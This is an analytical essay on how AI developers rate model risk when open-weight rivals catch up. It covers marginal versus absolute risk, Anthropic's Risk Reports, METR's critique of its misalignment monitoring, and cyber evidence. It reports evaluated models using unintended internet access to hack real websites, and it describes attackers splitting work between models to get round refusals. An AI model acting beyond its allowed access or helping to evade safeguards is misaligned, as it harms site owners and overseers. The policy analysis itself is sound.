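GAMAB, a principle from European transport regulation, stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good". Its baseline moves, as a post-AI baseline does, but it follows the state of the art. When a safer system comes into service, the next one has to meet a higher standard, and a badly run railway elsewhere doesn't lower that standard. Williams and colleagues cite GAMAB as an example of how other industries use marginal risk, and consider the comparison with competitors unusual. The clauses in OpenAI's policy and Anthropic's 2025 policy apply only when a competitor has weaker safeguards, so a competitor's behaviour can only lower the required protection.

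A similar rule for AI might require each new model, with its safeguards, to be at least as safe as the best-protected model of similar ability. Developers could not then use GLM-5.3 to justify weaker safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a similar commitment, in which developers adopt standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information about their safeguards to make that possible. How strict this would be depends on whether the baseline means best practice or the average, since the average can fall if some developers weaken their safeguards.

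GAMAB would not prevent risk creep, however, because ten new railways that each match the state of the art would together still have ten times as many accidents as one. GAMAB is an argument against using the weakest competitor as the standard, and it supports a fixed baseline only indirectly.

### What a fixed baseline costs

In the invented example, a developer with a fixed baseline keeps safeguards suited to a risk of 3, but once open-weight models match its model, even perfect safeguards reduce the risk by only 0.5. The Frontier Model Forum says that a static standard could put a developer at a disadvantage against less strict rivals, and that developers may be unable to maintain one without industry-wide standards.

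Anthropic later accepted a version of this objection. Its 2026 policy says the previous one promised to reduce its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet. The old promise was weaker than this account suggests, since the 2025 version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Still, Anthropic had publicly defended a fixed baseline, and it decided that it could not promise to act on one unilaterally.

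A fixed baseline can also make ratings less useful for comparing models. As more models pass a threshold set by the world of 2023, they all get the same high rating, including old ones that many competitors have matched. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* instead proposes a moving scale for open-weight releases. Models that exceed the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while those at parity would follow standard evaluation protocols. This directs scarce testers to what is new, but a given dangerous ability gets less scrutiny each year simply because the best closed models have improved. Developers could keep the baseline fixed and still distinguish between models by adding higher levels, as OpenAI has done with Critical above High.

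A fixed baseline is hard to test against. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to its 2025 policy that its comparison with 2023 is hard to make in practice, and it gets harder with time. Evaluators who want a control group without AI now have to find people who haven't spent years learning from it, and give them an internet without AI-written answers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* estimates risk without language models from historical frequencies and incident reports, but once attackers use AI routinely, new incidents can no longer inform that estimate.

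If evaluators make an estimate once and keep it, the estimate goes out of date as the rest of the world changes. An estimate of cyber risk from 2023 includes software flaws that companies have since repaired, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that threats evolve for reasons unrelated to AI. Anthropic's original approach dealt with this in principle by counting better defences and ignoring other companies' models. But defenders now use those models to find and repair flaws, so it is difficult to separate better defences from the models' effects. With a post-AI baseline, evaluators can at least run the model being rated and an existing one on the same tasks today.

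## The case for raising the rating

When a rival releases an equal model, a marginal rating falls and a rating with a fixed baseline stays the same. Neither rises, even though the release has made the world more dangerous. Someone who thinks a model's safeguards should match the danger of the world it operates in could conclude that the developer should raise its rating.

The example put the absolute risk of the developer's model at 3 by imagining a world with no other models. An assessor can also measure absolute risk among today's attackers and defenders. That means counting all the harm the model takes part in, without a discount for harm that other models would have done anyway. On this measure, absolute risk can change even if the model does not. A worse environment could then affect the rating in four ways:

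| What gets worse | Total risk | Absolute risk of the developer's model | Its residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models use up part of a fixed limit on total risk | Rises | Same | Same, but less of it is acceptable |
| Attackers have capable tools and need less from the developer's model | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Attackers turn those tools on the developer's own systems | Rises | Same | Rises |
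| Public defences are overstretched | Rises | Rises | Rises |

### A limit on total risk

Suppose a regulator limits total risk to 4.3. Before parity, total risk is 4.2 without safeguards, so the developer's model is within the limit. After parity, open-weight models account for 4, and the developer's model would add 0.5, bringing the total to 4.5. The developer now needs safeguards that remove at least 0.2, although its model hasn't changed.

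The result depends heavily on where the limit is. With a limit of 5, the developer would not have to do anything before or after parity. With a limit of 3.5, open-weight models alone would exceed it after parity, and even perfect safeguards on the developer's model could not bring the total under it. The overlap between models also weakens the argument, because parity shrinks both the developer's contribution and the room under the limit. A fixed limit matters most for risks that simply add up, such as accidents.

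US air-pollution law works similarly. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency limits the concentration of certain pollutants in outdoor air. In an area that meets the limits, a large new plant must use the best available control technology, which regulators choose partly by considering cost. In an area that exceeds a limit, the plant must match the lowest emission rate that similar plants have achieved, largely regardless of cost. Its owner must also secure cuts at other sources that are larger than the new plant's emissions. For smog, the required cuts range from 1.1 to 1.5 tons for each new ton, depending on how polluted the area is.

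The law also sets a lower threshold for counting a plant as major where smog is worse. In an area moderately over the smog limit, a plant is major if it emits 100 tons a year of a smog-forming pollutant, but in the most polluted areas 10 tons is enough. A plant that emits 60 tons a year can become major without emitting any more, because regulators have moved its area into a worse category. This is the closest parallel to raising the rating of an AI model that hasn't changed.

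However, the strictest controls apply only to new and expanded plants. Existing plants need controls that are reasonably available, taking cost into account. A matched AI model is more like an existing plant, so the law is a better precedent for strict conditions on the developer's next model than on the old one. A ton of pollution also adds to the air regardless of what nearby plants emit, while the second of two matched models may add little risk. And the law binds every plant in the area, whereas a developer that raised its own rating would bind only itself.

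A developer also could not easily reduce the risk from other models, since nobody can recall an open-weight model. But it could fund better defences. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing, the limited release of Mythos Preview, helped trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That work may offset some of the risk from later models, but there is no agreed way to measure how much risk is removed by repairing these flaws.

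### Attackers with better tools

An attacker who already has a capable open-weight model may need only a little help from the developer's model. Suppose an attack has two difficult parts and the developer's model can do only the second. The model is no use to an attacker who can't do the first. Once an open-weight model can do the first part, that attacker can use the developer's model for the second, so the absolute risk from the developer's model rises. Safeguards can fail in a similar way if the developer's model can do both parts but refuses the first because it is obviously malicious. The attacker can use the open-weight model for the first part and ask the developer's model for only the second, which may look like ordinary programming.

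This argument holds only if the two models have different strengths. If the open-weight model can do everything the developer's model can, an attacker has little reason to use both. So the argument applies less to a matched model than to the developer's newest one, which can still do things that no open-weight model can.

Attackers can also use open-weight models to break into the developer's systems. Suppose a model's absolute risk is 3 and its safeguards remove 90% of that, leaving a residual risk of 0.3. If better hacking tools make it easier to steal the weights or hijack customers' accounts, the same safeguards might remove only 80%, and the residual risk would double to 0.6. But attackers gain little by stealing a model when they can download an equal one for free, so this is again mainly a reason to protect the newest model better. GLM-5.3 may therefore have raised the risk of the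 closed models it had not matched more than the risk of the older ones it had.

There is some evidence that AI models can get into well-resourced companies. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Although these were the developers' own models rather than downloaded ones, and nobody was trying to steal weights, methods this basic do not require the newest model.

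### Overstretched defenders

If defenders are already busy with attacks that use open-weight models, an attack that uses the developer's model is more likely to succeed, and the damage may take longer to repair. Each misuse therefore does more harm, which raises the model's absolute risk.

Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. An exploit either works or doesn't, and automated tools handle such clear signals of success well. Defensive work often lacks such a signal. Defenders also act on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the disruption they were trying to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Martin reports that Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep up.

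The NCSC's annual report in November was more optimistic about the long run. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency believes defenders will keep a structural advantage because they own their systems and can monitor and change them, but only with investment and clear direction. Chismon's view fits with this if attackers benefit first and defenders catch up. In that case, a developer that raised a rating because defences were overstretched should expect to lower it later.

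### Who holds this view

No developer appears to have published a rule that raises a model's rating because another company has released a similar one. The clauses about competitors in OpenAI's policy and Anthropic's 2025 policy only allow weaker safeguards. A few policies could allow a higher rating. Microsoft, for example, considers conditions in society when it rates a model, and OpenAI must record what might undermine its judgement that a risk is acceptable.

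Developers have warned about open-weight models without concluding that they should raise their own models' ratings as a result. Fasano and colleagues think that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art. Two weeks later OpenAI rated Astra Critical, but it based that rating on Astra's own capabilities.

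The closest thing to an endorsement of raising the rating is advice to organisations that might be attacked. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, from 1 December, says progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports the agency's view that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely to be out of date. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that based its rating on the attackers and defences of 2025, although the NCSC wasn't writing about developers' ratings.

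### Lambert's argument and second thoughts

The argument for a higher rating depends on whether the world has become more dangerous. Anthropic warned when it announced Project Glasswing on 7 April that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, perhaps to people who were not committed to using them safely. It said the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to SemiAnalysis, and released the weights after two more weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners.

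A little over a month after that release, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued that such fears had been wrong, since GLM-5.3 had reached the abilities of Mythos and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He thought security incidents would clearly have increased, but that the leak would have accelerated existing trends rather than caused a step change. In his view, people who feared open-weight models were "set up to be wrong", having in effect predicted that the current ones would cripple cyber infrastructure.

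A month is a short time to judge this. Attackers need time to adopt a new tool, and victims may not notice or report a break-in for months. The claim about April is weaker still, because defenders had almost five months to use Mythos before GLM-5.3's weights came out. If little happened in September, that may be partly because defenders used that time well, and a leak in April would have removed their head start.

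In October vendors and researchers disclosed so many critical software flaws that some people called the month "Black October". On 25 October, in the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert and Florian Brand discussed whether they had been wrong about open-weight models. Five days later Lambert published a longer reconsideration, largely standing by an earlier post but admitting to being nervous about it. Lambert was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. Lambert also thought the post should have given more credit to people in AI safety who had reasonably described a new period of instability.

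Lambert still thought some of the warnings had been exaggerated, including those from Anthropic and the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". He considered the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" more reasonable, but added that the chaos had so far affected only those who run large digital products. Anthropic said only that the damage could be severe and gave no date, so it is hard to fault it for a failed forecast, but a quiet autumn also could not have proved its warning wrong.

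### More flaws found, and more harm done

Black October was mostly a rise in the number of flaws people had found. One of the best-known cases, PHP2Shell, involved two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported that PHP's developers scheduled emergency fixes after details leaked. Someone did try to attack the makers of Alpine Linux, an operating system, through their server for GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, and the makers rebuilt the server. The flaw was in Ruby, a programming language that GitLab depends on, and The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) notes that upgrading GitLab alone had not fixed it. Arghire's *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (2026) reported that a month earlier, attackers had started using a flaw in GitLab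 itself within a day of its disclosure. That speed is consistent with attackers using AI but doesn't prove it, because skilled attackers were that fast before AI models could help much.

The number of recorded software flaws is rising quickly. The industry body FIRST now expects about 66,000 new entries in the main public catalogue in 2026, or 181 a day, after the count ran 46% above its February forecast. AI-assisted discovery is one reason. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* lists two others, a sharp increase in advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub and a backlog of older flaws that one organisation has been adding to the catalogue. As it points out, not all of this is new risk. A flaw that has existed for ten years may become less dangerous once someone reports it and the vendor fixes it.

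Most of the known searches for vulnerabilities were also defensive. Besides the flaws found through Glasswing, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, in work with Chinese security teams. Linux kernel developers fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. These figures measure defenders' workload and are only indirect evidence of the damage attackers do.

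The NCSC's warnings in September and early November came with the caveat that observers had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the number of flaws. But on 24 November the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) gives no figure for the increase. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, and one of the AI tools involved, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

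A rise in AI-assisted attacks may not mean an equal rise in attacks overall, since some attackers may have switched tools. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that basic security practices could have prevented nearly all of what it had seen. It also found that the tools gave typical attackers speed, persistence and lower costs, but no new kind of capability. This is closer to Lambert's acceleration than to the disaster that Wiblin feared, but cheaper and faster attacks can still add up to much more harm.

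### How much of the harm comes from open-weight models

The NCSC attributed attackers' lower costs largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that companies run on their own servers. Open-weight models and closed models whose account checks have failed therefore both seem to contribute to the increase, but the agency did not say how much each contributed. The distinction matters for a rating because an attack through a reseller may count towards a closed developer's own residual risk, while an attack with the open-weight GLM-5.3 is part of that developer's environment.

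Lambert mentions the suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October but thinks it is a poor indicator of new harm because the industry has a long history of thefts.

The most direct evidence about open-weight models comes from an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. The patch gap is the time between developers publishing a fix for a security flaw and users receiving it, when attackers can sometimes work out the flaw from the fix and exploit it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap for an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. The model produced working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took up to 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing, and no provider's safeguards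 blocked the work. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed.

Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment, so the $1,000 covers only repeating an attack after that groundwork. A lone amateur might not be able to complete the groundwork. Lambert also points out that finding an exploit is only one of several steps before anyone suffers harm. But exploiting the patch gap used to take considerable time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model, and in this case a downloadable model was enough.

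The study also suggests that a surge in repairs can temporarily help attackers, because each published fix may give them a clue. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to release them, and then release them faster. Firefox and Chrome already ship weekly updates, but that may be too slow. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too.

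The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two of OpenAI's closed models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, took over a simulated company network in every completed test run, although the institute had planted no route in. The simulation had no defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended, so the NCSC's December assessment cautioned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The NCSC thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks, especially those that fall short of its security standards. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027.

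The evidence up to early December supports a higher estimate of total cyber risk than a year earlier, but nobody has measured how much higher or what share comes from open-weight models. Ratings such as High and Critical also each cover a wide range of risk, so an increase like the one in the invented example, from 4.2 to 4.5 (about 7%), would rarely move a model from one level to the next. Overstretched defences could be a stronger reason to raise the rating. Lambert cites a report that emergency responders were strained after Black October and reads it as a sign that the system was working. That may be right, but strained responders also have less capacity for the next attack.

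### Does a raised rating still describe the model?

People use a rating to learn what a model can do. If a developer raises it because of a rival's release, readers can no longer tell whether the model has become more capable or the world has become worse. Two identical models could get different ratings if their developers assessed them in different months. Raising ratings in response to rivals would also be unfair to careful companies, because Z.ai's competitors would have to pay for stricter safeguards after Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with weak ones.

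A higher rating can be accurate for an AI model that has not changed if attackers have learned to do more with it or defenders can no longer contain its misuse. Dam safety offers a partial precedent. US regulators classify a dam by the harm its failure would cause, separately from its physical condition. If people build houses downstream, regulators can move the dam into the high-hazard class, and its owner may have to meet stricter standards even though the dam is the same. Engineers call this hazard creep. The new rating may be unfair to the owner, but it is accurate because a failure would now kill more people.

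This answer does not work for a limit on total risk. If other models already create all the risk the limit allows, the developer's model is no more harmful than before, and the stricter requirement is a way of sharing a burden. Air-pollution law keeps a plant's emissions separate from its regulatory status. A plant that becomes a major source because its area's air quality has worsened still reports the same 60 tons of emissions, so anyone can see that its status changed because of the area's classification.

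A developer that raises a rating when defences weaken should also lower it when they recover. But it can do that, as Anthropic's first policy did, without lowering a model's rating just because open-weight models have matched it.

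## Keeping the rating absolute and arguing marginal risk separately

A developer can also rate its model's risk on its own and consider other models only when it decides what to do. In the invented example, the developer would still report 3 after open-weight models matched its model, and could reserve the marginal figure of 0.5 for its argument for keeping the model in use. A reader who rejects that argument can still see how dangerous the developer thinks its model is.

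Anthropic has set out this approach most fully, in its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 3.0 of 24 February 2026. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, appears to be the latest. The policy covers four threats: known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, new kinds of such weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research and development. It does not cover cyberattacks, so it has no threshold for the abilities in which GLM-5.3 caught up. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the think tank GovAI note that Anthropic removed its earlier references to cyber operations without explanation, and suggest that it may no longer expect such attacks to cause a catastrophe.

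### How the Risk Reports work

Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, its experts assess the absolute risk that remains after the company's own safeguards. They also discuss whether its models have crossed any thresholds and whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk "in absolute terms", even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

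The next step, "marginal risk analysis", takes other developers' models into account. Anthropic uses the term to mean arguing that its own systems pose relatively less risk once one considers the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A downloadable model is the clearest case of an unavoidable risk because its developer can't withdraw it, as a rival could with a closed model.

Extra rules apply if Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own impose a high "absolute" risk across the industry, which here means the combined risk from all developers, and if its case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk. The Risk Report must then also cover:

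- how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
- how that comparison affected the risk assessment;
- any benefits of keeping its existing models or building more advanced ones;
- what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve the report and then share it with the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the Trust must also approve the report. Anthropic does not define a "major role" or a "high" industry-wide risk, and it leaves judgement calls about interpreting the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who normally approve the report.

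These rules also require a separate estimate of industry-wide risk. After parity in the invented example, all the models together add 3.5 to the risk in a world with no AI. Adding up absolute ratings would not give this figure, because two developers that each reported 3 would seem to have added 6.

If safeguards removed 90% of the risk from the developer's model, the developer would report 0.3 instead of 3 and would have little need to mention its competitors to justify going ahead. A marginal argument is therefore most useful to a developer whose own safeguards are inadequate.

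### Where other models could still affect a rating

Anthropic sets its 2023 baseline in a footnote to its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses that threshold if a well-resourced team could use it for work that would "otherwise" require one of a few hundred or so world-leading specialists. The footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means. Without this baseline, Anthropic could argue that its model does not cross the threshold once an open-weight model can do the same work, because the team would no longer need a specialist.

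The threshold for known kinds of weapons has no such footnote. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Anthropic then recommends that developers make a strong argument that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, but does not state the baseline for that comparison. If the baseline is 2023, a new open-weight model does not change the comparison. If it is the present, people who use a matched model may be hardly more likely to cause harm than they would be with the open-weight one, and a developer could meet the standard with weak safeguards. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic compared this threat with the online resources of 2023, which favours the 2023 baseline, but the current wording allows either.

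Anthropic has limited what it could gain from the second reading by promising to maintain or improve its existing protections against this threat whatever its competitors do. These protections include misuse filters, controls on who can get an exemption from those filters, and security measures.

### Why Anthropic separated the two

Anthropic's official reason is that total risk depends on several developers, so one that paused alone might not make the world safer. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of the policy, gives a reason that has more to do with ratings. The old policy could have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down alone if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards would be strong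 enough in time. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure, but expected honest reports to be easier to write once a high rating no longer had such consequences.

Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone of the danger. A developer may be unable to show that a risk is low long before it can show that the risk is high, and Karnofsky calls the period in between a "grey zone". In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections because it could no longer argue well enough that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer that paused in this zone might look alarmist, and its competitors might find it easier to raise money and recruit.

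Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't, because that would have let it use the exception for careless competitors. The incentive remains under the new policy, since a small marginal figure still helps justify a release. But Anthropic now has to report that figure beside an undiscounted rating, so readers can see how much of the case for release depends on it.

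Anthropic describes the situation as a collective action problem, but Karnofsky does not see the race to build powerful AI as a coordination problem. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, Krueger's suggestion that developers who trusted one another would hold back is too optimistic, at least for those companies.

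### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic has made three commitments that depend on what its competitors do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if its use in AI research has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its models if necessary? |
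|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk | To reduce risk at least as much as they do | Yes |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

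In all three cases, competitors can only cause Anthropic to raise its safeguards, whereas its earlier clause allowed it to lower them when a competitor's were worse. However, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards, but now starts from a lower level and promises stricter ones only if others adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

The first two commitments would not apply to an older model that an open-weight one has matched, unless both were highly capable. Even then, a single careless competitor would release Anthropic from the second commitment, which applies only if all competitors have strong safety measures. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the commitments also do not cover the situation he considers most likely, in which Anthropic has no significant lead and a strong competitor has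 worse safeguards. An equally capable open-weight model would create that situation.

Karnofsky describes these commitments as a signal of Anthropic's intentions rather than a robust solution, and expects their benefits and drawbacks to be small. One reason for keeping them modest is that Anthropic cannot easily find out what safeguards its competitors have, or even what their unreleased models can do. This is a weaker reason for caution about open-weight models than about closed ones, because anyone can download open-weight models and test how easily their safeguards can be removed.

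### The first two Risk Reports

Neither of the first two Risk Reports appears to have relied on marginal risk to justify going ahead. Anthropic published the first in February under version 3.0, and Karnofsky wrote at the time that the company had not yet gone ahead with high-risk AI systems. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on its findings, says two of the four threats were rated higher than in February, though neither went above "low".

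Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) welcomes the August report's coverage of both absolute and marginal risk. A company can discuss marginal risk without depending on it, and one that rates its own risks as low has little need to point to its competitors. However, low ratings for Anthropic's models do not show that risk across the industry is low. Showing that would require assessing other developers' models separately, including open-weight ones.

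The extra rules on marginal risk apply only after Anthropic has recognised that the risk is high, so they depend on its ability to detect high risk. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found reasons to doubt that ability. In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from misalignment was probably low. But they thought this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

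Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review, but it did not redact anything, and they did not change their conclusions. METR's review suggests that the Board and the Trust might never have to vote on a marginal argument, because Anthropic might not notice when one had become necessary. The review does not show that Anthropic's ratings are wrong.

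Two failures support this concern. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filter gap lasted eleven months. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found these incidents only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Anthropic did disclose the filter gap in the Risk Report. This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that the new system encourages honesty, although admitting a failure is easier when the rating stays at "low".

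METR also reviewed Anthropic's assessment of automated research, and originally found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low (METR, 2026). In November, after getting extensive access to non-public data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer that ignores competitors when rating its model avoids one source of error, but it can still misjudge the model itself.

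### What a high rating would change

Disclosing a high risk does not by itself restrain anyone. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have credibly signaled danger and might have led to wider action. A Risk Report that finds the risk unacceptably high but still justifies deployment "will not trigger the same reaction". They think dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

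They nevertheless came to see the new policy more favourably. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer honesty about its constraints to a promise it would not keep. They also value the Risk Reports, although Anthropic still largely assesses itself. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

Mowshowitz was more critical and objected that nothing in the policy would automatically stop a release. Anthropic has to make a strong argument for safety, but it also decides whether the argument is strong, so outsiders have to trust it. The change of policy has made this harder for some of them. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. The old policy always allowed revisions, but Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the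 impression that it was binding.

The clearest restraint on a marginal argument is that it needs approval from the Board and the Trust. Mowshowitz would extend this requirement to any substantial increase in capabilities, and Williams and Freund suggest board approval for models above a certain capability level. Extending it makes sense because the present rule depends on which argument Anthropic uses, not on how high the risk is. If Anthropic rated a risk as high and justified going ahead by the benefits alone, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve the report themselves. Requiring wider approval for every high absolute rating would close this gap.

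Since version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, the Trust can also request an external review of a Risk Report. It had not requested one for the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should at least do so next time. METR's reviews show what outsiders can add, but without a request from the Trust, the policy requires an external review only when a report covers highly capable models and is significantly redacted.

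Publishing the ratings could also restrain a developer indirectly. Karnofsky thinks the old policy influenced Anthropic mostly because its staff knew that the leadership supported its public goals, and hopes that outsiders will now compare companies' Risk Reports and press for better ones. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first, but changed his mind after reading the August one, because Anthropic had disclosed alarming information that it did not have to. Pressure from outsiders works only if they can check what a company reports. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can clearly verify or refute.

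In October Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the new policy against Nathan Calvin, who had criticised the company for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei argued that the company needed the flexibility, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The policy also leaves Anthropic free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, as the company clarified in April (Anthropic, 2026). By late September, according to Cotra, both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing down some of their training to improve safety. They did so after a series of incidents with misaligned models, not because a Risk Report had rated the danger as high.

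## How to tell whether an open-weight model has caught up

A developer that cites an open-weight rival to justify going ahead, under OpenAI's clause or in one of Anthropic's Risk Reports, relies on the claims that the rival is as capable as the developer's own model and has weaker safeguards. Researchers usually check the claim about capability by measuring how many months open-weight models trail closed ones.

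### How researchers measure a lag

The method is to find the date when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a test, then count the days since. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the highest-scoring open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. No better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days.

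This kind of lag grows by a day each day and falls when someone releases a better open-weight model. Raschka found that several major open-weight models were behind by 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) to 175 days (Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December) when they came out.

Scores are uncertain, so researchers also have to decide when an open-weight model counts as having matched a closed one. In May, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index of general ability. It treated an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. If it had required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, the lag would have been six months.

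The better rule depends on what the estimate is for. Defenders who want early warning should assume the open-weight model has caught up when the evidence is unclear. A developer that wants to relax its safeguards should use the stricter rule, because if it overestimates the open-weight model, it will remove protection from a model that attackers can't yet replace.

### Lags on cyber tasks

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute tested two open-weight models and found them four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on 70 short tasks each testing a particular skill, such as reverse engineering. On longer simulated attacks, it did only as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The institute had previously measured lags of six to ten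 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks. But on the main simulated attack it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and wasn't the best model of its time in cyber ability. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found GLM-5.2 strongest on short, bounded tasks. AISI gives less weight to its long simulations because it has fewer of them, and it can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or can't sustain a long plan. The cause matters less for a risk rating, since either weakness would stop an attacker who depended on the model to do everything.

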